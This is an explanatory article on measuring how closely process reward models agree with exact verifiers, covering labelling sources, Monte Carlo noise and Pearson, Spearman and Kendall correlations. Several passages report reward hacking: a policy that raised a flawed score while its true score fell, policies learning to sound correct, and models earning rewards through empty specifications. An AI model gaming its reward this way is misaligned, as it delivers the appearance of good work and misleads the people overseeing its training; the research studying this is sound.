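# Measuring how closely process reward models follow a ground-truth verifier, with rank correlation

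## What does it mean for a process reward model to track a ground-truth verifier?

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score the intermediate steps that a large language model writes out when answering a hard question. Developers use these scores to choose among finished answers, to guide the writing of new ones, or to train the model that writes them. A ground-truth verifier is a procedure, such as a proof checker, a simulator or a program run, that computes an output's true score exactly. Where such a verifier exists, researchers can score the same outputs with both and measure how closely the scores agree. Rank correlation, which compares how the two scorers order the same outputs, is a natural measure of this agreement.

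In a simple word problem, Ana buys five boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 18 pencils, and shares the rest equally among three children, so each child gets 14. Suppose a language model writes the four steps below to solve it, and an exact arithmetic checker and a PRM both score them. The PRM's scores are invented for illustration.

| Step | Exact checker | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Five boxes of 12 hold 5 × 12 = 60 pencils. | 1 | 0.98 |
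| 2. After giving away 18, Ana has 60 − 18 = 48. | 0 | 0.55 |
| 3. Three children get 48 ÷ 3 = 16 each. | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4. The answer is 16. | 1 | 0.30 |

Step 2 is wrong, since 60 − 18 is 42. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer and gives the whole solution 0. A process reward gives each step its own score, as in both columns. A prefix is the problem together with the steps written so far, so this solution has one prefix ending at step 1, another ending at step 2, and so on. A PRM usually scores each step from the prefix ending at that step alone (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*), so it can also score an unfinished solution.

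Even in this simple example, the true scores depend on whether each step is judged on its own or together with the steps before it. Step 3 divides 48 by 3 correctly, but 48 is the wrong number to divide. The checker in the table takes earlier results as given and tests each step on its own. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does the same with steps of formal logic. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels prefixes, and once a prefix contains an error, every continuation of it is also wrong. The checker's column would then read 1, 0, 0, 0. The PRM's score of 0.80 for step 3 is close to the true score only under the first convention.

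A solution can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", and the task is to decide whether C follows. The solution correctly derives B, but then claims to derive C from B and "A implies B" instead of from B and "B implies C". The outcome reward is 1 because C does follow from the premises. A logic solver, however, marks the second step invalid because it finds a case where B and "A implies B" are true and C is false. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) inspected a mathematical model's correct answers by hand and found flawed steps behind a substantial share of them, with a larger share on harder problems.

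### Training a PRM and using it

To build a PRM, developers commonly start from a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. They collect step-by-step solutions, attach a label *y* to each step (1 for good, 0 for bad), and adjust the model so that its scores *r* make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

L = − Σ [ *y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*) ]

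Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The PRM's score of 0.55 for the wrong subtraction adds about 0.8, while a score of 0.95 would have added about 3. The labels come from human annotators, exact checkers, or sampling, where a model finishes the solution several times from the same prefix and the label records how often it reaches the right answer.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which trains on pairs. The model scores two steps or partial solutions, *u* and *v*, of which *u* is the better, and training minimises −log σ(*f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*)), where *f* is the raw score and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. Training therefore gives meaning to the order of such a PRM's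 scores but not to their level.

The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N selection. The policy, the model that writes the reasoning, produces N complete answers to one problem. An aggregation rule combines the PRM's step scores for each answer into a single number, and the answer with the highest number is selected. For Ana's pencils, taking the minimum or the last score gives 0.30, and taking the product gives about 0.13.

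PRMs can also guide a search while the answer is still incomplete. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a beam search that starts with a fixed number B of prefixes, samples several possible next steps from each, scores the resulting prefixes with the PRM, keeps the highest-scoring B, and repeats. Unlike in best-of-N, a scoring error can make the search permanently drop a promising prefix before the answer is complete.

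The last use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the policy. In group-relative training (GRPO, group relative policy optimisation), the policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training weights each answer by its score minus the group's mean score. Many versions also divide this difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. If all the scores in a group are equal, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

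### Two targets: step validity and prefix value

Developers train PRMs towards two different targets, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the same name for both. Step validity is whether a step follows correctly from the problem and the earlier steps. Prefix value is the probability that a given model, continuing from a prefix, reaches a correct answer. Unlike validity, prefix value depends on which model continues the text, so the same prefix can have a value of 0.2 for a weak model and 0.9 for a strong one.

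A step can be valid but make the problem unsolvable. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, pushing a box into an unmarked corner is legal, but no later move can get the box out. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026), which generates training data from Sokoban and ten other planning domains, calls such moves dead ends. The push has a validity of 1 and a prefix value of 0, so a PRM score of 0.1 is close to its prefix value but far from its validity.

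The reverse happens when a policy recovers from a mistake. Suppose that after writing 60 − 18 = 48, the policy notices in seven continuations out of ten that 48 + 18 is 66, corrects the figure to 42 and ends at 14. The step then has validity 0 and the prefix has value 0.7. Someone who wants to find errors in a proof needs validity as the reference to compare the PRM with, while someone deciding which prefix to continue needs value. A correlation computed against the wrong reference would understate how well the PRM does its job.

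Some references combine the two. Pisano and Navigli give 0 to a move that the rules forbid, 0.25 to a dead end, 0.5 to a move that forces the player to return to an earlier state, 0.75 to any other move that is not part of a shortest plan, and 1 to a move that is. Software can assign each move to a category by fixed rules, but Pisano and Navigli chose the numbers, and they could have given a dead end 0.1 instead. Comparing ranks removes the dependence on the spacing between the numbers, but the result still depends on the decision to place dead ends above forbidden moves.

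Researchers disagree about which target is better. Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM should judge the current step, whose correctness is already fixed, and that labels based on future success also depend on the luck and skill of the model that wrote the continuation. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. The PRM trained on human judgements of steps was much better at locating the first error in a solution, with an average F1 score (here the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions) of 56.5 against 40.1. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM trained on sampled continuations did slightly better, averaging 65.9 per cent correct answers against 64.9, but a plain majority vote among the eight answers beat both at 66.2. The training sets also differed in size and in their problems, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the target.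 It does show that we need to specify the reference before we can say which PRM is better.

Setlur and colleagues argue instead that a process reward should help the policy reach the correct final answer, regardless of whether each step is correct, because the policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover that answer. Their preferred target is progress, the change in prefix value from before a step to after it. For example, a step that merely restates the question is valid, so it scores 1 for correctness. For a capable model, the prefix value might be 0.9 both before and after that step, so its progress is 0.

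The target also affects how step scores should be combined. If the scores estimate validity, taking the minimum or product makes sense because one broken step breaks the argument. If they estimate prefix values, the last score already takes account of the whole solution, and multiplying in the earlier ones counts the same evidence repeatedly. As expected, Zhang and colleagues found that in best-of-N selection the last score worked best for PRMs trained on sampled continuations, while the minimum or product worked better for those trained on judgements of steps.

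### Levels, order and the best item

A PRM can agree with a fixed reference in level, in order, or in its choice of the best item. Agreement in level is calibration. Among steps that score 0.8, about 80 per cent should be correct. If the PRM estimates value instead, a prefix that scores 0.8 should lead to a right answer about 80 per cent of the time. Rank agreement requires only that better items score higher than worse ones. Agreement on the best item is weaker still, since it requires only that the top-scoring item be truly the best of its set.

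Three answers to one problem are enough to separate the first two.

| Answer | True score | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.98 |

The PRM ranks the three answers correctly but gets every score wrong. Best-of-3 still picks C, the best answer, but a rule that accepts any answer scoring above 0.5 would wrongly accept A. The wrong scores also affect group-relative training. The true mean is 0.5, so B should receive a reward of +0.1, but the PRM's mean is 0.93, so B receives −0.02. Training would therefore make B less likely, although it is better than its group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation would not help, because that changes the reward's size but not its sign.

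A PRM can be calibrated without ranking steps at all. If half of all steps are correct, a PRM that gives every step 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Ranking most answers correctly also doesn't guarantee a good choice. If a PRM sorts 99 answers correctly but puts one terrible answer above them, almost every pair is in the right order, yet best-of-100 returns the terrible answer.

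*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a scorer orders outputs by its selection error, the probability that it prefers the truly worse of two outputs, with ties counting as one half. A perfect order gives 0 and random guessing gives 0.5. None of these measures shows which individual scores are reliable. Li and colleagues point out that, in general, a PRM's single score shows which candidate ranks higher but not how firm that preference is. They train a PRM to output a second number that estimates its own reliability.

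### Why train a PRM where an exact verifier exists

The verifier is often missing when developers need it. Checking a final answer requires knowing the right answer, and Setlur and colleagues point out that developers have that answer for training problems but not for a user's new question. Exact checks can also be slow. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite CodeScaler, a learned scorer for code that re-ranks candidate programs with much less delay than running their unit tests.

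Many exact verifiers judge only the finished output, and a single verdict on a long solution gives little training signal. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded a model only for stating the right decision, nearly every answer soon earned full marks, and 137 of 150 training steps provided no signal. Scoring each step can provide more signal. Setlur and colleagues report that training with learned rewards for progress was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with a learned outcome reward, and accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher.

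The evidence is mixed, though. The same paper puts the earlier gains from automatically labelled PRMs at only 1 to 2 per cent, and Liu and colleagues conclude from the literature that outcome rewards sometimes beat PRMs in reinforcement learning. A likely reason, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a PRM that rewards plausible-looking steps can teach the policy to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. Some developers therefore give the exact check priority. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, a method for code that adds a reward for the quality of the reasoning only when the final program is correct.

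The remaining reason concerns research more than products. In law, medicine or open-ended writing, no procedure computes the true score, so when a policy's reward rises during training, nobody can tell whether its work has improved or it has found a weakness in the scorer (reward hacking). In a checkable domain, researchers can train on the imperfect score and track the exact score at the same time. Arunkumar and colleagues had a model explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, few enough to compute exactly which features of a request decided the outcome. They then trained the model on a deliberately flawed version of the exact score. The flawed score ended at 0.940, so the run would have looked successful without the exact verifier, but the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

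It is still unclear how much such a test bed reveals about domains where steps can't be checked. Some evidence suggests that skills carry over. Kamoi and colleagues trained PRMs on 40,000 steps that formal tools had labelled and tested them on mathematics in ordinary language. The probability that a correct step outscored a wrong one (the AUC) rose from 0.76 to 0.86 for one base model and from 0.67 to 0.77 for another. Pisano and Navigli likewise found that adding planning data to the usual training sets improved PRMs on mathematical and other reasoning. Both results concern what a PRM learns from exact labels. They don't establish whether a PRM's agreement with the truth, as measured on logic or planning, stays the same on legal argument. That is harder to test because it requires a reference in the second domain as well.

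## Where do exact step scores come from, and how exact are they?

A reference score can be wrong in two ways. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a soundness error as accepting an incorrect step and a completeness error as rejecting a correct one. An exact verifier makes neither error about the property it checks, but that property may not be the one a researcher cares about. For example, checking with a calculator that x = 14 solves an equation doesn't show that the equation fits the problem.

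Balcan and colleagues require an ideal verifier to judge a step's validity only if all earlier steps are correct. After an error, the verifier may give any answer. A PRM's scores can therefore be compared with a true value only up to and including the first error, unless researchers adopt a convention for later steps, as with step 3 of Ana's pencils.

### Planning simulators

A formal planning problem lists the possible states, the actions, the conditions each action requires and the state it produces, so software can compute exactly what any action does. Pisano and Navigli used problems written in a standard format, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), to build PDDL2PRM, a dataset of 984,974 scored steps from 14,714 problems.

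Their program starts in a problem's initial state and draws several random actions, some of which break the rules. For each action, it checks whether the rules allow it, computes the resulting state and runs a planner to find a shortest plan from there to the goal. It uses these results to place the action in one of the five scored categories described earlier, and a template turns the action into an English sentence. The program then advances the state by one optimal action and repeats the procedure until it reaches the goal. Any plan the planner finds is a shortest one because its search never overestimates the remaining distance.

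This produces a graded score without human labels or a language model. Most steps score 0, 0.5 or 1. Dead ends, which score 0.25, are rare because many of the domains stay solvable from almost any state. A rank correlation on this dataset would therefore mostly test whether a PRM can tell those three levels apart.

The simulator checks only actions, not the wording around them. Each step in the dataset is a template sentence for one action, whereas a language model also restates the question, explains its steps and revises earlier ones. Only optimal actions advance the state, so every scored action starts from a good position, and the prefixes differ from those a policy would produce if it had gone wrong five steps earlier.

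Pisano and Navigli mixed the planning data into two existing mathematics training sets, PRM800K (human labels) and Math-Shepherd (labels from sampled continuations). They tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The average F1 score rose from 30.4 to 44.0 with Math-Shepherd and from 60.6 to 62.9 with PRM800K. The score of a stronger existing PRM barely changed, from 73.5 to 73.6. The mixed training sets were about twice as large as the originals, so some of the gain may come simply from having more data.

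### Formal proof tools

Kamoi and colleagues labelled 20,000 steps of formal logic with Z3, a solver that looks for counterexamples. They labelled another 20,000 steps from school-level word problems with Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs). For the word problems, the conditions of the problem became premises and a proposed answer became the statement to prove. The labels are binary, and the dataset was designed so that half of the steps are wrong.

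Such a tool checks only the formal text it receives. If the premises misstate the word problem, a valid proof can support a wrong answer. Formal standards can also be stricter than the task requires. In one problem, the task was to find the integer x for which x/7 lies between 3/5 and 7/9. A solution rounded an upper bound from 5.444… to 5.44, which cannot change the answer, 5. The PRM trained on formal labels gave this step 0.68, while the same model without that training gave it 1.00. If the reference is a human judgement of whether the step is acceptable, the lower score is an error that the PRM learned from exact labels.

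Lean, another proof assistant, checks proofs written as a series of commands called tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes group-relative training in which Lean supplies a reward for the whole proof and a separate reward for each tactic. This improved results on two formal mathematics benchmarks. Lean determines which tactics fail, but the researchers chose the size of the rewards, and the best choice varied somewhat between models and datasets. They did not compare Lean's results with those of a learned PRM, because training one requires large sets of labelled steps, which do not yet exist for Lean.

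*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise a model that checks proofs in ordinary language. The model labels every numbered step as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole proof. For a proof that contains an error, the reward for the step labels is

R = (share of correct steps labelled correct) × (share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect)

Suppose a proof has nine correct steps and one incorrect step. A model that labels every step correct has 90 per cent accuracy but earns 0, because the second factor is 0. A model that catches the error but wrongly flags three correct steps has only 70 per cent accuracy but earns 6/9 × 1 ≈ 0.67. The product prevents a model from earning rewards by approving every step, a strategy that plain accuracy would encourage when errors are rare.

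Formal tools can also check whether a program meets a written specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a model can earn the reward by writing a weak or empty specification. For example, the specification for a sorting program might only require the output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the proof that it does is valid.

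### Constraint propagation on logic puzzles

In a logic grid puzzle, clues determine which person has which pet, job or house. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model solves such puzzles one claim at a time, for example "Alice has the cat". A program called a constraint propagator checks each claim against a grid of the values still possible for each person. When it accepts the claim about Alice, it removes the cat from everyone else's options, and if this leaves someone with a single option, it fills that in too. It rejects any claim that contradicts the grid, so each claim gets a binary score.

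The propagator checks whether a claim is consistent with the claims it has already accepted, which is weaker than checking whether the claim follows from the clues. Suppose the clues imply that Alice has the fish and Bob has the cat. The grid starts with every option open, so if the model's first claim is that Alice has the cat, the propagator accepts it. This soundness error makes the propagator reject the later, correct claim that Bob has the cat, which is a completeness error.

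These puzzles allow a stricter reference. Usmanova and colleagues required every puzzle they wrote to have exactly one solution, but their check found two puzzles with two solutions. When the solution is unique, the clues imply a claim if and only if it matches that solution. Comparing claims with the stored solution would catch the false claim about Alice at once, but it would still score a lucky guess as correct.

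The reported gains are weak evidence of the consistency check's quality, because the full system also gives the model hints about which open question has the fewest remaining options. On 35 puzzles from a public benchmark, the full system solved 97 per cent, while the same model reasoning step by step without it solved none. In a separate test, the model solved every puzzle with the hints alone and 72 per cent with the consistency check alone.

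### Program execution

Running a program on test cases gives a binary score if it must pass them all, or a graded one if the score is the share it passes. The score is exact for the inputs tested but doesn't measure how the program behaves on others. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list might start its running maximum at 0. It would pass every test whose list contains a positive number but fail on a list of only negative numbers. If a program has few possible inputs, researchers can run all of them, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with their access-control program.

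Running code also works better for checking finished programs than for checking steps, because half a function usually cannot run. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM for code on 1,745 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. To label a step, they had a model complete the program eight times from that point and ran each completed program on the tests. The check on each completed program was exact within the limits of the tests, but the step label also depended on which completions the model happened to write.

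*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a more direct check on steps. Each building block of a program declares the types of input it takes and output it returns, and software checks every step against that declaration. The check is exhaustive for structural properties, so it does not depend on which test inputs are chosen. It cannot detect a step that returns a list of numbers as declared if the numbers are wrong.

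### External tools combined with search

For mathematics in ordinary language, *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked individual steps with Wolfram Alpha, an online system that solves equations and does other calculations. In one example, a solution simplified a pair of equations and arrived at x = 14. Wolfram Alpha solved the same equations and returned x = 14 and y = 6, which confirmed the step. It could also have confirmed the step if the solution had correctly solved the wrong equations.

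To catch such errors, they combined the tool's verdicts with the final answer. A tree search tries several next steps from a prefix, completes the solution from each, and scores the result as

u = (1/*n*) Σ *d*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + β*F*

Here *n* is the number of later steps before the final answer, *v*ⱼ is +1 or −1 according to the tool's verdict on step *j*, and *d*ⱼ is a weight. *F* is +1 or −1 according to the final answer, and β sets the weight of *F*. The search adds the tool's verdict on the current step to u. The PRM learns from the sign of the combined reward, used as a binary label.

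PRMs trained on labels that combined both sources reached an average F1 of 39.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 35.0 for labels from the tool alone and 1.7 for labels from final answers alone. But the combined label no longer measures a single property. Suppose all weights and β are 1, the tool rejects a step but accepts every later one, and the final answer is right. Then u is 2, and adding −1 for the rejected step gives 1, so the label is still positive unless later filtering removes the example. A correlation with such labels would be hard to interpret as agreement about either validity or prefix value.

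### Human step labels

People can judge reasoning that no tool can parse, including whether an equation fits the problem, but they are expensive and often disagree. In PRM800K, annotators marked steps as good, neutral or bad. Pisano and Navigli note that the project kept annotators who matched expert labels more than 75 per cent of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. Kamoi and colleagues report that 30 per cent of the solutions annotated for ProcessBench were discarded because agreement was too low. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably also removes the hardest cases, so a PRM may agree more closely with the published labels than it would with careful judgements of every solution.

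Researchers must also decide how to treat "neutral" labels. Many count them as good, which makes the labels binary. Pisano and Navigli trained one model both ways on PRM800K, and its average F1 on ProcessBench was 46.9 with three levels and 45.3 with two.

Human labels aren't always better training data than automatic ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on equal amounts of each. With 10,000 examples, the average F1 was 35.0 for their automatic labels and 25.9 for the human labels in PRM800K. With 40,000, the scores were 39.7 and 39.0.

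### Monte Carlo estimates and their noise

The most widely applicable method is the sampling described earlier, which needs only a known final answer. From K completions of the same prefix, it estimates the prefix value as

q = (number of correct completions) / K

This Monte Carlo estimate can take K + 1 values, although developers often reduce it to a binary label. It requires K completions per step.

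The estimate is noisy because K is usually small. If the true prefix value is p, the standard error of q is √(p(1 − p)/K). With eight completions and a true value of 0.5, this is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. Two prefixes whose true values are 0.5 and 0.6 will often come out in the wrong order. Halving the standard error takes four times as many completions.

The noise limits how high a correlation can be. Reliability is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between prefixes. If the true values p have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, their variance is 0.04 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.5 − (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.21. With eight completions, the noise variance is then 0.21/8, or about 0.026, and reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.026), or about 0.60.

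The attenuation formula gives the effect on a Pearson correlation:

r observed = r true × √reliability

The noise leaves the covariance between the PRM's scores and the reference unchanged on average, but it increases the reference's variance, which lowers the correlation. A perfect PRM, with a true correlation of 1, would show a correlation of only √0.60, or about 0.77. An observed correlation of 0.60 would correspond to a true one of about 0.77. The maximum observable correlation rises slowly with the number of completions.

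| Completions per prefix | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The ceiling also depends on how much the true values differ. If their standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.2, as it might be among prefixes of a single problem, eight completions would give a reliability of 0.25 and a ceiling of 0.50. A low correlation might then be due more to noise in the reference than to the PRM.

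For rank correlations, the formula holds only approximately. Noise is much more likely to swap the ranks of two prefixes when their values are close, so its effect depends on how the values are distributed. Eight completions also allow only nine different estimates, which creates many ties. For either kind of correlation, the formula assumes that the reference's errors are unrelated to the PRM's scores.

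### Why Monte Carlo labels can hide invalid steps

That assumption fails when researchers use Monte Carlo estimates as a stand-in for validity and the PRM was trained on the same kind of estimate. If the policy often recovers from a certain mistake, both the training and test labels for that mistake are high, and the PRM learns to score it highly. More completions would reduce the random noise but not this shared error. In the example below, the PRM has learned the prefix values perfectly.

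| Step | Validity | Prefix value | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and easy to continue | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Invalid but easy to correct | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Valid but hard to continue | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The PRM ranks the steps in the same order as the prefix values, so its rank correlation with them is 1. But its AUC for separating valid steps from invalid ones is 0.5, no better than chance, because it scores the invalid step below one valid step and above the other.

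Binary labels can make the problem worse. Liu, Lu and colleagues labelled a step 1, meaning good, if any of its eight completions succeeded. A step with prefix value p therefore gets the label 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. If the policy recovers from an invalid step only 30 per cent of the time, that step will still be labelled good in about 94 per cent of cases.

The PRMs that Pisano and Navigli trained show the same pattern. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the model trained only on Math-Shepherd labels passed 96.7 per cent of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 4.0 per cent of the flawed ones. Problem difficulty is unlikely to fully explain the missed errors, because the same base model trained on PRM800K found the first error in 49.7 per cent of the flawed solutions, though it was also much stricter and passed only 57.3 per cent of the sound ones. Testing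 the Math-Shepherd model on more Monte Carlo labels might not have revealed its weakness.

### What exactness costs

Exact labels avoid this problem, but only in domains where someone can write down the rules. Balcan and colleagues point out that formal verification does not extend directly to many areas where people use language models. Researchers therefore have to show that what a PRM learns from exact labels also works in other domains, and the evidence so far is mixed.

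Pisano and Navigli trained one PRM on planning data alone. Its F1 score was 91.3 on new problems from familiar planning domains and 84.0 on Rooms, a domain they had kept out of training. On the mathematics problems in ProcessBench, it averaged only 18.4, against 60.6 for the PRM trained on PRM800K. Training on planning data thus carried over to a new planning domain but helped little with free-form mathematics. They therefore recommend mixing the planning data with more natural reasoning.

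Kamoi and colleagues had more success with formal data alone. As well as detecting errors better, their PRMs chose slightly better answers to mathematical problems in best-of-7 selection. Accuracy rose from 53.0 to 54.7 per cent with one base model and from 64.8 to 66.2 with the other. On three tasks unlike the training data, such as finding a free slot in a schedule, it rose from 74.0 to 80.0 with the first model but only from 69.7 to 70.7 with the second. This dataset may have worked better than the planning data because language models wrote its steps, which made them more varied than template sentences. But the two experiments also used different base models and training methods, so we can't tell from them whether this is the reason.

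Agents carry out tasks by taking actions in software or on the web. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the correctness of a single action is often unclear and that developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. Such estimates again rely on sampled continuations, which are noisy. Planning problems resemble agent work because each action changes the state, but their rules are complete and their actions have predictable effects. Neither Pisano and Navigli nor Kamoi and colleagues tested whether their PRMs could judge an agent's actions in software or on the web.

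## How do rank correlations compare two sets of scores?

A correlation coefficient summarizes the agreement between a PRM's scores and the reference scores as one number between −1 and 1. Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, Spearman's rho uses their ranks, and Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of outputs the two scorers put in the same order. The hypothetical scores below, for six solutions to one problem, show how the three differ.

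| Solution | Exact score | PRM X | PRM Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

X and Y use the same six scores but assign them to different solutions. From best to worst, the true order is A B C D E F, X's order is D A B C E F, and Y's is A B F C D E. X differs from the true order only in ranking the mediocre D first, and Y only in ranking the worst solution, F, third.

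### Pearson's r

If *x* is the PRM's score for a solution, *y* is its reference score, and x̄ and ȳ are the two means, then

r = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √( Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)² )

A solution raises the numerator if both its scores are above their means or both are below, and lowers it if one is above and the other is below. The coefficient r is 1 only when the points (*x*, *y*) lie on a rising straight line. In the example, r is 0.55/√(0.64 × 0.70), or about 0.82, for X and 0.34/√(0.64 × 0.70), or about 0.51, for Y. X has the higher r because it gives low scores to both of the worst solutions, while Y gives F a score of 0.85.

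Group-relative training can normalize each answer's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Pearson's r over the group is then the average product of the normalized reward each answer gets from the PRM and the one it would have got from the exact verifier.

One extreme value can dominate r because r depends on the distances between scores. In *Ties Matter*, a study of automatic scores for machine translation, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) add one distant point, which both scorers rate at 100, to a small set of noisy scores. With that point, r is 0.99 and tau is 0.82. They recommend reporting r and tau together when both the spacing and the order of the scores matter.

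### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of outputs and *d* is the difference between an output's two ranks. X moves D up three places and moves A, B and C down one place each, so Σ*d*² is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 and ρ is 1 − 72/210, or about 0.657. Y moves F up three places and C, D and E down one place each, which gives the same sum and the same ρ. Outputs with equal scores usually share the average of the ranks they occupy. The simplified formula then no longer holds exactly, but Pearson's formula still works on the shared ranks.

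### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of outputs. A pair is concordant if the PRM and the reference put the same output higher, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ-a = (C − D) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The denominator of τ is the number of pairs, which is 15 for six solutions. X misorders D against each of A, B and C, and Y misorders F against each of C, D and E. Each therefore has 12 pairs right and three wrong, so both have τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

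The corrected version, tau-b, allows for pairs with equal scores. If T_P pairs tie only in the PRM's scores and T_R pairs tie only in the reference, then

τ-b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + T_P)(C + D + T_R) )

The first bracket is the number of pairs whose reference scores differ, and the second is the number whose PRM scores differ. Without ties, both brackets equal the total number of pairs, so tau-b equals tau-a.

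Rho and tau are on different scales. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, note that rho is about one and a half times tau for many continuous distributions with weak dependence. For two normally distributed scores with Pearson correlation r, the exact relations are

ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)  and  τ = (2/π) arcsin(r)

If two sets of scores are jointly normal and their Pearson correlation (r) is 0.6, Spearman's rho is 0.58 and Kendall's tau is 0.41. A researcher who reports a rho of 0.58 and another who reports a tau of 0.41 may therefore have found the same level of agreement.

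Small samples can produce high correlations by chance. Six solutions have 720 possible orders, and 49 of them have three or fewer discordant pairs, which gives a tau of 0.6 or more. A PRM that ordered the solutions at random would therefore reach that tau about 7 per cent of the time. For large samples of unrelated scores without ties, the formulas of Walz and colleagues give standard errors of about 2/(3√*n*) for tau and 1/√*n* for rho, or 0.07 and 0.10 with 100 outputs. These formulas assume independent outputs, so they usually understate the uncertainty for steps from the same solution, which are not independent.

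### Rescaling and calibration

Applying a strictly increasing function to every PRM score keeps the scores in the same order, so rho and tau don't change. For example, suppose each of the six solutions has ten steps, and the PRM gives every step of a solution the same score *s*. Taking the minimum gives the solution a score of *s*, and taking the product gives *s*¹⁰. The product spreads the high scores apart and squeezes the low ones together near 0. Pearson's r for X falls from 0.82 to 0.42, but rho stays at 0.657 and tau at 0.6.

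Applying an order-preserving transformation to the numbers being ranked doesn't change their rank correlation, but applying it to the step scores before combining them can. Suppose one solution has step scores of 1.0 and 0.2, and another has 0.65 for both steps. The second solution has the higher mean, 0.65 to 0.60. If we square every step score before averaging, the first solution has the higher mean, 0.52 to 0.42. Taking the minimum or the last score avoids this problem, because each uses a single step score.

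Because of the same property, rank correlations do not measure calibration, as in the earlier example of the three overrated answers. Even Pearson's r does not change if we replace every score *s* by 0.9 + 0.1*s*, because that rescaling is linear. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that best-of-N and beam search need only the relative order of the scores, so they work equally well after such a change. The rescaling must be the same for all the outputs in a ranking, which matters when researchers pool several problems.

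### Where in the ranking the errors lie

X and Y have the same tau and the same rho, but best-of-6 selection with X returns D, worth 0.4, while selection with Y returns A, worth 1.0. Both coefficients treat an error at the top of the ranking like an equally large error further down, so neither shows where the errors are.

Tau describes a different use exactly, the choice between two outputs drawn at random. Without ties, C + D is the number of pairs, so τ = 1 − 2D/(C + D), and the share of pairs in the wrong order is

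selection error = D/(C + D) = (1 − τ)/2

For both X and Y, this is (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2. The average loss from such choices is also the same in this example. Each PRM makes three errors, with losses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.08 over the 15 pairs. The two PRMs differ only when we choose from more than two solutions.

*Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced HE-R+, a benchmark of 164 programming problems with five programs each. Each program's reference score is the share of tests it passes. The paper compared learned reward models with language models that write their own tests. Both scored finished programs, not individual steps.

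| Scorer on HE-R+ | Best program ranked first | Worst program ranked last | Mean rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B (reward model) | 77.4% | 53.5% | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (writes tests) | 73.8% | 79.7% | 0.77 |

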